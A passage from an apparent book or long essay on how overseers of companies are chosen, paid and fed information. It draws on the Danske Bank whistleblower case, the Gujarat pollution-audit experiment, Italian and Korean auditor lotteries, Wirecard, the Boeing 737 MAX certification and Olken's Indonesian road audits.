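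A sudden rise in complaints therefore may not mean that a company is getting worse. But the study doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Well-run companies may get both more reports and fewer lawsuits because their employees expect somebody to answer.

### Danske Bank

Howard Wilkinson ran the Baltic trading business of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, from its branch in Estonia. The branch kept accounts for thousands of customers outside Estonia, many of them in Russia and other former Soviet countries. About €200 billion passed through these accounts between 2007 and 2015. A law firm that later investigated for the bank expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious.

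The official overseers had several chances to notice. In 2007 Estonia's regulator criticized the branch, and Russia's central bank warned of possible money laundering worth billions of roubles a month. In 2012 the Danish regulator, the FSA, asked Danske about the foreign customers. According to the FSA, the heads of legal and compliance replied that they were well aware of the risks and that internal audit had assessed the branch's processes. Internal audit's reports on the branch were generally positive until 2014. Head office had little means of checking, because the branch ran its own computer system and kept many documents in Estonian or Russian.

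On December 27, 2013, Wilkinson reported a British partnership with an account at the branch. He could find no procedure for reporting it, so he wrote to senior executives directly. RTÉ reported that his message went to the executive board, group compliance and the internal auditor, and that in its title he accused the branch of "knowingly dealing with criminals". He sent three more reports by the end of April. The third listed twelve partnerships that shared one address in Potters Bar, a town north of London.

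The reports had some effect at first. Internal auditors examined the branch in February 2014 and found serious failings, and an outside consultancy confirmed them in April. The branch later ended its business with 853 foreign customers. But the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), by the law firm Bruun & Hjejle, describes how the bank then lost track of the allegations.

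Danske's legal department hired a consultancy to investigate the allegations, but two members of the executive board overturned the decision. In May the lawyers passed the matter to the compliance department with what they called a "full list" of the allegations, which omitted some of them, including Wilkinson's claim that employees had colluded with customers. In June compliance reported that five allegations were true, two were still under review, and seven were unverified or only partly verified. It proposed very little action on those seven.

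In July the division responsible for the branch suggested to internal audit that the bank had investigated every allegation. Internal audit repeated this in its October report to the executive board and the audit committee. Meanwhile Estonia's regulator had sent the bank a draft report that one compliance employee called "brutal to say the least", but neither the executive board nor the directors received a copy. The minutes of an executive board meeting record that there was "no cause for panic". Bruun & Hjejle conclude that both boards received "comfort that had no basis", which closely fits Power's argument.

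Wilkinson warned Danske in early April 2014 that he would go to the Estonian authorities himself if it did not promise a full investigation. The bank answered that nobody had found any breach of Estonian law. He resigned on April 28 and signed a non-disclosure agreement in return for severance pay. The agreement barred him from telling anyone what he knew unless the law required it, according to *Money Laundering* (2018), the slides he showed the Danish parliament. Danske did not begin to release him from it until June 2018, and only to let him speak to the Danish regulator.

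The bank closed the foreign business in 2015, after its last partner bank for dollar payments had withdrawn and Estonia's regulator had issued its final report. Newspapers began to expose the scandal in 2017. Danske published the law firm's report in September 2018, nearly five years after Wilkinson's first message, and its chief executive resigned. The firm, Bruun & Hjejle, also did other work for Danske and did not describe its inquiry as fully independent. It found that the chief executive, the chairman and the directors had not breached their legal duties to the bank. In 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

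### The price of speaking

A sceptic could argue that Wilkinson mainly needed a reason to go to the authorities straight away. In *Response to Questionnaire* (2018), his written answers to the European Parliament, Wilkinson explains that he never considered this before he blew the whistle, because he expected a Nordic bank with an excellent reputation to act. By the time he threatened to go outside the bank, he was about to leave. A protected channel to the regulator, with a reward for reporting, might have saved several years.

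But few people would want to be in his position. He could not find similar work in Estonia, moved his family to Britain and left the finance industry, where he had earned many times his later income. Someone who received his report in 2014 revealed his identity to at least one employee at the branch, and in September 2018 an Estonian magazine published his name.

His experience seems fairly typical. Of the employees in the fraud study who gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The group had fewer than 20 people, but all of them had decided that speaking was worth the risk, so those who stayed silent may have expected worse. More than a third of the employees who spoke did so anonymously. Half of the outside auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around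 15 percent of those whose client's fraud came to light in some other way.

Insiders also tend to speak late. WorldCom's accountants knew about the false entries for more than a year before the internal auditors found them. Wilkinson worked for the branch's owner from the start of the period but said he saw no sign of trouble until 2013, probably because his job was trading. Liability comes even later, because a court needs some harm to consider. It can make other ice cream companies more careful, but it did not help the people who ate Blue Bell's ice cream.

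Even a brave and early insider needs somebody with power to listen. Whistleblowers at Wells Fargo had complained years before the scandal broke.

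## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the overseer

Supporters of the four views disagree first about who should appoint the overseer. Whoever appoints and pays an overseer can also reward silence.

Suppose an audit firm discovers that the brake maker has overstated its profits. If the firm says nothing, it keeps a client worth $2 million in future profit but runs a 5 percent risk of being exposed and charged a $10 million penalty, an expected cost of $500,000. Silence is therefore worth $1.5 million more to the firm than reporting. A government could make reporting more profitable by raising the chance of exposure above 20 percent or the penalty above $40 million.

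A regulator could also remove the $2 million if it assigned auditors to companies by lottery and paid them a flat fee from a fund to which every company contributes. The audit firm would then earn the same whatever it reported, and it would only risk the penalty by staying silent. But the brake maker could still offer a bribe of more than $500,000. The firm could also save money by skipping tests unless somebody checked, because its fee would be the same however little work it did.

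### Testers who compete for customers

Car owners in New York State can choose who tests their exhaust. The state licenses private garages, dealers and petrol stations to carry out the emissions tests and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. With the price fixed, a garage can still attract customers by passing their cars. The test fee is small compared with what a returning customer spends on repairs over the years.

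*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, this let through about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

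The researchers could not observe cheating directly, so they looked for patterns it would produce. Stations that only test their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a power company, did not become more lenient when they had rivals nearby. Mechanics can also cheat by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer, which the testing rules made easier for cars from before the 2001 model year. Nearby rivals raised the pass rate for those older cars but had almost no effect on newer ones. Newly opened stations, which needed customers quickly, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Together, these patterns are hard to explain without cheating.

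In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its stations, some of them undercover, and revoked or suspended 175 licences. For the stations, the risk of punishment evidently did not outweigh the value of a loyal customer.

Competition usually improves a service, but here customers wanted a lenient test rather than the accurate one the public wanted. Credit ratings may work in a similar way. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that corporate debt ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. If so, having only four very large audit firms is less of a drawback than it seems, at least while clients choose their auditors.

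### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat created a scheme under which highly polluting factories hire private auditors to measure their emissions. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

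Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution board to change the scheme for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that came under it around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of these for a treatment with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
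2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

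The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of those plants too, to compare what auditors reported under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were very unreliable. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent were above it. Auditors reported 73 percent of their readings as between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while only 19 percent of the engineers' readings fell in that range. An auditor inventing a reading has reason to put it just under the limit, where the plant complies but the result isn't suspiciously good. Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

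The treatment cut these false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors in the treated group still reported more than twice as many readings just under the limit for soot and dust as the engineers found. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that hired them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. This result also counts against the idea, which Duflo and colleagues cite from work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, that auditors can't be impartial about a client no matter how they are paid.

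About six months after the last audits, a survey found that the treated plants' emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than those of the other plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few untreated plants with extremely high readings account for part of this gap, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

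This is probably because accurate reports changed a plant's behaviour mainly when it expected the board to act on them. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so in under 10 percent.

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts produced the results, because every treated plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would keep winning business even with back-checks. And if a lottery assigned the auditors but the fee was too low, they could not afford to do the tests.

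When the bonus for accuracy began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports at the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, although something else that affected only the treated plants could have changed at the same time. A regulator who copied the lottery without the checks would not know whether it would work.

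Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Taking the choice away in Italy and South Korea

An Italian reform came closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Until 2011, mayors chose the professional auditors who check their town's budget. The government replaced this with a lottery, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that had not yet done so.

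Before the reform, which introduced drawing auditors by lot, 57 percent of auditors got a second term, 31 percent lived in the town they audited, and 7 percent shared a surname with a local politician. All three figures then fell to about 1 percent. Towns with an auditor drawn by lot increased their budget surplus by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent. They did this by collecting over 20 percent more property tax, apparently from people who had been avoiding it, rather than by cutting spending. The improvement was larger in towns that had shown signs of a cosy relationship, such as an auditor who lived locally.

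The reform achieved these good results without back-checks or bonuses, which suggests that how auditors are chosen matters a lot. But the results measure how well towns met the national government's budget targets, not whether the audits were accurate. Mayors disliked the reform enough that in 2019 the large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

The evidence from South Korea is more mixed. Under a law that took effect in late 2018, listed companies and large unlisted ones choose their own auditor for six years, then the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that the system was associated with better accounts. They judged this mainly by how much companies smoothed their profits from year to year.

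The Korean Accounting Association, in research for the government, found no clear improvement in audit quality, according to Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. One sign of manipulated profits fell to zero, but in 2019, the year before the auditors chosen by the regulator started work, according to Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. Companies argue that the prospect of a new auditor caused the change and that it doesn't matter who picks the new one. They may be right, because an auditor who knows that another will soon see the same files has a reason to work carefully, much as the Gujarat auditors did when engineers might repeat their readings.

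### Regulators who approve and companies that pay

Many governments use an arrangement in which the company pays the overseer and an official has some control over who the overseer is. In Britain the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, can order a bank or insurer to undergo a review by an outside expert, whom the law calls a "skilled person". The FCA always decides what the review covers, and the firm pays for it. Reviews completed in the 2025/26 financial year cost £2.5 million on average, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*.

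The FCA ordered 31 reviews that year. It appointed the expert itself in five, and the firm under review appointed the expert in the other 26. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* explains that the firm has to get its choice approved. Between April and June 2026 the FCA ordered eight more reviews and appointed none of the experts itself.

The firm under review usually picks its own reviewer, but it may never need another such review, so the reviewer has little repeat business from it to protect. The FCA, however, approves experts every year, and only 11 consultancies did all 31 reviews in 2025/26. A consultancy known for leniency might please future clients but risk the FCA's approval. The FCA's control over the scope is probably at least as important. By contrast, Enron chose the law firm that looked into Sherron Watkins's complaint and told the lawyers not to second-guess the accounting.

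### Boeing's compliance consultant

When American prosecutors settle a criminal case with a company, they sometimes require an independent monitor, an outsider who checks whether the company keeps its promises. In 2021 Boeing settled a charge that it had deceived regulators about a flight-control system linked to the two 737 MAX crashes. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to build an adequate anti-fraud programme, and that July Boeing agreed to plead guilty.

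The plea deal would have put Boeing on court-supervised probation and required an independent monitor for three years. Families of people who died criticized the deal for giving Boeing some say in choosing the monitor (Washington Legal Foundation, 2024). In December, Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, objecting that diversity policies at Boeing and in the government could make race a factor in the choice (OPB, 2025).

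The *Non-Prosecution Agreement* that Boeing and the U.S. Department of Justice signed in May 2025 replaced the monitor with an "independent compliance consultant" for two years. Boeing proposes the consultant, and the department has 30 days to approve the choice. The department may consider only whether the candidate has the right experience, has no interest in the company and promises not to work for it for two years afterwards. Boeing can reject any recommendation but must tell the department why. The consultant's reports normally stay secret. The consultant may not review Boeing's design, engineering or manufacturing decisions, which aviation regulators continue to oversee.

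Boeing may not retaliate against the consultant, who must report directly to the department any evidence of a crime and any case where Boeing withholds information without good reason. The department justified the lighter arrangement by citing Boeing's improvements to its compliance programme and closer supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration since January 2024.

Boeing had a say in picking the overseer under both deals, so the new deal weakened oversight less by changing who chooses than by removing the court's supervision and cutting a year from the term. In November 2025 the judge allowed the new agreement to stand and dismissed the criminal charge, according to Claims Journal (2025). Some of the families asked a federal appeals court to intervene, and the court scheduled a hearing for February 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*.

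### Comparing the designs

The table shows what the overseer in each arrangement could lose by reporting a problem. The last column is a judgement based on the incentives, not a measurement.

| Design | Who chooses | Who pays | What a critical report could cost the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee | The company's directors | The company | The client |
| Skilled person, usual route (FCA) | The firm, with the regulator's approval | The firm | Nominations by other firms |
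| Skilled person, direct route (FCA) | The regulator | The firm | Little, unless the regulator dislikes the finding |
| Boeing's consultant (U.S. Department of Justice) | Boeing, with the government's approval | Boeing | Similar work at other companies |
| Gujarat treatment (Duflo and colleagues) | A lottery | A common fund | Nothing, if the back-check agrees |

A common fund for paying auditors needs a source of money. In Gujarat, the researchers raised it. A permanent fund would need a levy, like the fee on listed companies that supports the American audit regulator. Evaluators of AI models also need a source of funding. Investors could also pay for reports. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at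 stake. But investors can free-ride on reports that others have paid for.

Fixed terms and rules that allow removal only for cause limit dismissal, but they don't determine who appoints the overseer. A fixed term helps most if nobody can renew it. In Italy, choosing town auditors by lottery improved finances more in towns where the last auditor before the change was in a first term, and could hope for a second, than in towns where the auditor was already in a second term. Vannutelli treats this as suggestive evidence that the hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient.

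Terms can also be too short. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found worse audits at companies whose audit partner had a shorter time to serve. They suggest that such a partner has less to gain from doing the job well and learns too little from the previous partner. A rule that an overseer can be removed only for cause protects the overseer only as long as somebody enforces it. Even a simpler rule requiring notice did not save the jobs of the inspectors general dismissed in January 2025.

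### Whether assigned auditors know enough

Defenders of company choice reply that directors know what kind of auditor they need. A brake maker would look for a firm that understands factories, while a lottery might assign it one that has spent ten years auditing hotels. Duflo and colleagues accept part of this argument and suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn each client's books, as in financial auditing. Measuring the smoke from a boiler, by contrast, is much the same job at every plant.

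The loss of skill would have to be large to cancel the gain in honesty. Suppose the brake maker's chosen auditor finds 80 percent of problems and reports 30 percent of those, so 24 problems in 100 are reported. An assigned auditor who finds only 50 percent but reports 80 percent of those would report 40. The assigned auditor would report fewer than the chosen one only by finding less than 30 percent of problems. These numbers are invented, and a company whose chosen auditor was more honest would have less to gain.

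About 60 percent of the auditors in Italy's new pool had never audited a town before, though they had as much private-sector experience as the others. In small towns, most of the improvement came where the lottery assigned one of these newcomers, perhaps because they weren't used to being lenient. Larger towns, which could only receive experienced auditors, also improved. But in a later version of the study, Vannutelli reports that the gains grow with the auditor's expertise, which suggests a trade-off between expertise and impartiality. A regulator can reduce this trade-off by limiting the lottery to qualified firms, if there are enough of them.

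The other objection is cost. Ji reported in *Four Years of Accounting Reform* that audit fees in South Korea surged under the new law and that companies strongly opposed it. Some of the increase may have paid for work that auditors had skipped, as in Gujarat, where the old price did not cover a proper test.

### An experiment that could settle it

The best study would vary the parts of the Gujarat reform separately. Some plants would get an auditor by lottery and others would choose their own. Within each group, a common fund would pay some auditors and the plants would pay the rest. Some auditors under each of these four arrangements would also face back-checks that affect their pay or future work. Engineers would need to make unannounced visits to a sample of plants in all eight groups and measure pollution, without the auditors knowing, to check whether the audit reports were accurate.

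A sample of 473 plants would be too small, since each combination would have only about 59. Detecting whether two parts reinforce each other takes roughly four times as many plants as detecting an effect of the same size from one part alone, so the experiment would need close to 2,000 plants to match the precision of the original.

New York's emissions testing programme is large enough for an experiment on whether stations cheat less when car owners don't choose or pay them. The state could assign some owners to a station by lottery, pay some stations from a fund, and use undercover cars with known faults to measure how often each kind of station cheats. This would answer the question for a simple test with a clear right answer, but we would learn much less from it about company accounts, where an auditor has to use judgement and the truth may take years to come out.

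In financial auditing, a government could decide by lot which companies get an auditor from the regulator and which keep choosing their own, and pay a separate team to repeat a sample of audits in both groups. South Korea already has most of the system this would need, but its regulator assigns auditors on a fixed schedule, not at random. The study would have to run for at least two full terms so that assigned auditors had time to learn their clients' books and companies had time to find new ways to win them over.

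## How information is filtered before it reaches the overseer

An auditor chosen by lottery and paid from a common fund has no reason to please the brake maker she audits, but she still has to ask it for the test records. Its managers know which records exist, where they are and who can explain them, so they can often decide what an honest auditor sees.

### Ways of losing information

An awkward test result from the factory floor may never reach the auditor. If it goes through four people first, and each passes it on 80 percent of the time, she hears of it about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). If she reads the technician's log herself, she doesn't depend on those four people to pass the result on.

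Managers can also choose the sample an auditor sees. An auditor who asks for "some test forms" will get tidy ones, and the clerk who picks them may think he is being helpful. Managers can limit the scope of an investigation before it begins, as Enron did when its lawyers looked into Sherron Watkins's complaint.

A technician will choose his words with care if a manager or company lawyer sits in on his interview, even when the lawyer has a proper reason to be there. Delay also keeps information from overseers, because they have deadlines. A contract that arrives two days before the report is due is not much better than no contract, since nobody has time to check it.

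Claims of secrecy are hard to judge because some are legitimate. Banks have to protect customers, and AI developers have trade secrets they may not want outside evaluators to see. But the overseer can't tell a good claim from a bad one without reading the withheld record. One solution is to let a third party, such as a judge, read it in private and decide whether the claim is legitimate.

An overseer with full access may still not know what to ask for. At Danske Bank's Estonian branch, language alone was a barrier for head office. Resident examiners who have come to share a bank's outlook may also stop asking for information.

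### What a random sample catches

Suppose the brake maker has 10,000 test records and 2 percent of them are false. The auditor draws 150 at random. Each has a 98 percent chance of being sound, so the chance that all 150 are sound is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. She therefore has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false record. The result would be almost the same if the company had ten million records and 2 percent were false.

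If the plant manager picks the 150 items for the overseer to check, he can choose them all from the 9,800 sound ones, and she will find no problems. The same could happen if she asked for 5,000.

An auditor needs a larger sample to find rarer problems. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false record, she needs to check roughly 3 divided by the share of records that are false, or 150 records if 2 percent are false and 1,500 if 0.2 percent are. If she recognizes only half of the false records she sees, the effective share drops from 2 percent to 1 percent, and her chance of catching one in a sample of 150 falls to about 78 percent.

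The calculation is valid only if the list she draws from is complete. If the failed tests are in another database, a random sample from the main one won't include them. She can check by taking 50 brakes from the warehouse, reading their serial numbers and looking for the matching tests.

### McKesson & Robbins

F. Donald Coster, the president of the large American drug company McKesson & Robbins, was really Philip Musica, a swindler with earlier convictions. He and his brothers, who also used false names, invented a trade in crude drugs that the company supposedly kept in Canadian warehouses, and forged the paperwork for it. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, compared the papers with one another and found that they agreed. They did not inspect the drugs or ask the supposed customers whether they owed the money, and the profession's rules did not then require them to.

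The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, became suspicious because the crude-drug business reported good profits but never seemed to produce cash. The fraud came out in December 1938, and Musica shot himself. About $19 million of the company's $87 million in reported assets did not exist.

The auditors of McKesson & Robbins did a lot of checking, but they compared papers from the Musica brothers, who ran the fraud, with other papers from the brothers. In 1939 the American accountants' professional body made it normal practice for auditors to attend stock counts and to write to customers to confirm their debts, which gave auditors some evidence that management had not handled.

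### Wirecard

Wirecard, the German payments company, reported most of its profit from business it ran through three partner companies. The partners processed card payments for merchants Wirecard referred to them, and they owed Wirecard a share of the fees. They supposedly paid most of that share into escrow accounts, where a trustee held it as security against losses.

After the *Financial Times* questioned this business, Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees management in a German company, hired KPMG in October 2019 to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) explains how Wirecard recorded the escrow money. Each quarter the trustee confirmed a single balance for each Wirecard subsidiary concerned, without listing any payments, and Wirecard's accountants entered the new total. The trustee also sent balance confirmations to Wirecard's auditor,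 EY, and these matched the books.

KPMG asked for bank statements covering about €1 billion of receipts from 2016 to 2018, since the trustee was not the bank, but got none. Wirecard said the trustee had ended the relationship in late 2019 and no longer answered. KPMG could verify only €85 million, which Wirecard's partners had paid into accounts at the company's own bank.

KPMG's investigators ran into several of the other filters too. Wirecard repeatedly postponed interviews, delivered some documents months late and others not at all, and sent almost everything as electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. It provided a list of the management board's resolutions, then supplied a resolution that was not on the list. It also said there were no formal minutes of its meetings with the partners before 2018, but EY handed over minutes from 2016 and 2017 on April 23, 2020, the day before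 KPMG stopped taking evidence.

Wirecard blamed the pandemic for the late documents and said third parties controlled most of the data, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit*. KPMG accepted that the pandemic had delayed replies from the banks, but it had started work months before the lockdowns, so the pandemic can't be the full explanation.

KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the revenues existed. Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence, but left out that KPMG had also been unable to confirm the revenues. A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) claimed that the revenues had been verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts", although KPMG had written that its work was not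 such an audit. Investors could check these statements against the full report, which Wirecard had also published. The share price fell by about a quarter on the day the report came out.

In June the two Philippine banks that supposedly held Wirecard's money said the documents were false. Wirecard announced on June 22 that €1.9 billion was missing, according to ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator. The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reported that the former head of accounting had admitted forging documents that KPMG had requested, but denied any part in the wider fraud.

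KPMG had tried to get evidence that did not come through Wirecard's management, but it had not obtained enough. In March 2020 its staff visited a branch of one of the banks, where an employee told them that the balances belonged to Wirecard. KPMG wanted confirmation from the bank department that handled such inquiries, which had not yet replied. Wirecard also supplied more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. KPMG compared them with the partners' statements, and the totals differed by at most 0.017 percent. Even a large amount of raw data is weak evidence if both sides of the comparison come from the people under suspicion.

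### The 737 MAX

Boeing's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), could demand almost any document, and it received a great many. Boeing had mounted larger engines on the 737 MAX, further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. When the nose was already high, these engines could push it higher. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In both 737 MAX crashes that sensor was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

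Boeing had a financial reason to play down the MCAS software. CBS News reported that Boeing could have lost up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone if regulators had required simulator training for pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes a 2013 internal email in which an employee warned that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing instead presented it to the FAA as a change to an existing system.

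In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on each stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA staff involved in test flights knew about this, but important certification engineers did not. A panel of aviation regulators from several countries found that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS in fragments, to groups that were not in touch with one another. The panel thought that engineers who understood the whole system would probably have asked for a special review, which would probably have found the danger.

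Boeing disputes that it hid anything. Its lawyer told the committee that employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it new. The committee's Democratic majority staff replied that the problem was how Boeing had communicated this. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process.

An overseer with complete access to information can still miss a problem if nobody points out which parts matter. Gates (2021) explains in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to say which changes are significant. This let Boeing direct the regulator's attention. A committee chairman complained that Boeing had sent a "massive amount of data" without ever highlighting MCAS as new.

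The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. It at first kept the review of the MCAS software for itself, but late in the process it handed final approval to Boeing. FAA certification engineers examined the software in detail only after the first crash, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

HeraldNet's *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for ‘horrific culmination’ of failures* reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, a result he considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees delegated to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the House committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

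Delegated staff may have had reason to keep quiet. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the international panel was concerned about "undue pressures" on them, and the committee obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey that pointed to the same problem. Boeing later settled two FAA cases for $1.21 million. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, both included allegations that these employees were pressured or interfered with.

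Some of the filtering happened inside the FAA. Its managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The agency was also short of engineers, and Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) describes the shortage as a continuing problem.

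Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing still inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure when the 737 MAX was being recertified after the crashes. A test can mislead an overseer as much as a document can if the company being examined helps run it.

### Getting around the filter

Overseers have a fairly standard set of countermeasures, and each one works against a particular kind of filtering.

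| Countermeasure | What it defeats | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct confirmation from a bank, customer or supplier | Forged or altered papers | Someone outside the company who is helping with the fraud |
| Surprise visits | Staged inspections | Problems that leave no trace on the day |
| Raw records | Summaries rewritten on the way up | Invented data, or more data than anyone can read |
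| Random selection | Samples picked by management | An incomplete list |
| Private interviews | Minders | Fear of punishment afterwards |
| A published list of what management refused | Delay, claims of secrecy and narrow scope | Readers who take no notice |

Direct confirmation is reliable only if the right party replies. The overseer should find the address herself, because a forger can supply a letterhead and a telephone number. She also needs to write to whoever holds the asset, which at Wirecard meant the bank, not the trustee.

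Surprise visits give an organization no time to prepare, but the person who can answer the inspector's questions may be away. The inspector also needs to know how to check what is there. In the American salad oil scandal of 1963, inspectors certified tanks that held mostly water with some oil floating on top.

Private interviews are easy to arrange, but the company will often know who was in the room. The overseer can interview many people, including some chosen at random, so that nobody can trace a remark to one technician. She also needs a tip channel that the company does not run. At Wirecard, KPMG relied on the company to forward relevant messages from its internal whistleblower system, and the company reported that there were none. Some third parties contacted KPMG directly, in some cases anonymously.

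A published list of refusals is probably the most underrated of these measures. It lets readers draw their own conclusions from what was withheld, and management has to weigh the embarrassment of a refusal against whatever the document contains, although the list does not itself get the overseer more documents. KPMG's report had a short section on delayed documents, cancelled work and missing access to computer systems, which was one of its most informative parts. The list works less well if the company can edit the report before publication.

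None of the six remedies makes up for a lack of skill, so an overseer that lacks it has to hire specialists. The remedies also wouldn't have helped the FAA's engineers much, because they had the raw records. It would have been better to require the company to list every change since the last approved version, and to make one FAA engineer responsible for understanding the whole system.

### Olken's village roads

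Auditors with good access still miss a good deal. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) found this in an experiment covering 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. Government auditors normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. Olken randomly chose groups of neighbouring villages, where villagers learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come. The auditors would check the accounts, inspect the road and read out their results at an open village meeting.

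To measure theft, Olken sent engineers who had nothing to do with the audits. The villages didn't know they were coming. The engineers dug ten holes at random places in each road to see how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost without theft.

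The gap between what villages said they had spent on a road and what engineers estimated it had cost averaged 27.7 percentage points in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2 points in villages certain to be audited, a drop of about 30 percent. The estimate is somewhat uncertain, since one analysis gives a drop of only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance, though most of the others give about eight. The audits also seem to have been worth the money, since each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

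In Olken's study of village road projects, almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages where officials knew that auditors would come. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of these villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept the expenditure ledger properly, and 38 percent had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Very few findings, if any, were strong enough for a prosecution. Villages with better paperwork did have less money missing, so the auditors were not wasting their time or simply taking bribes. But their scores for the physical condition of the road did not indicate how much was missing, which engineers found out by digging.

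Officials also seem to have cheated where it was hard to check. They reported accurate prices, which anyone can verify with a supplier, but exaggerated the quantities of material, which lay under the road. In audited villages, relatives of the person running the project became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it, and the auditors did not examine who got the jobs. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that officials replaced one kind of corruption with another, though relatives may also have been more reliable workers.

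Olken also gave some villages hundreds of anonymous comment forms, and a member of the research team summarised the replies at public meetings. When neighbourhood heads handed out the forms, missing spending did not fall. When schools sent them home with children, it fell by roughly five to nine percentage points, although the smaller estimates could be due to chance. Villagers could write whatever they liked in both cases, but the replies that came through the neighbourhood heads were more favourable, presumably because the heads gave the forms to their supporters.

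### How much access is enough

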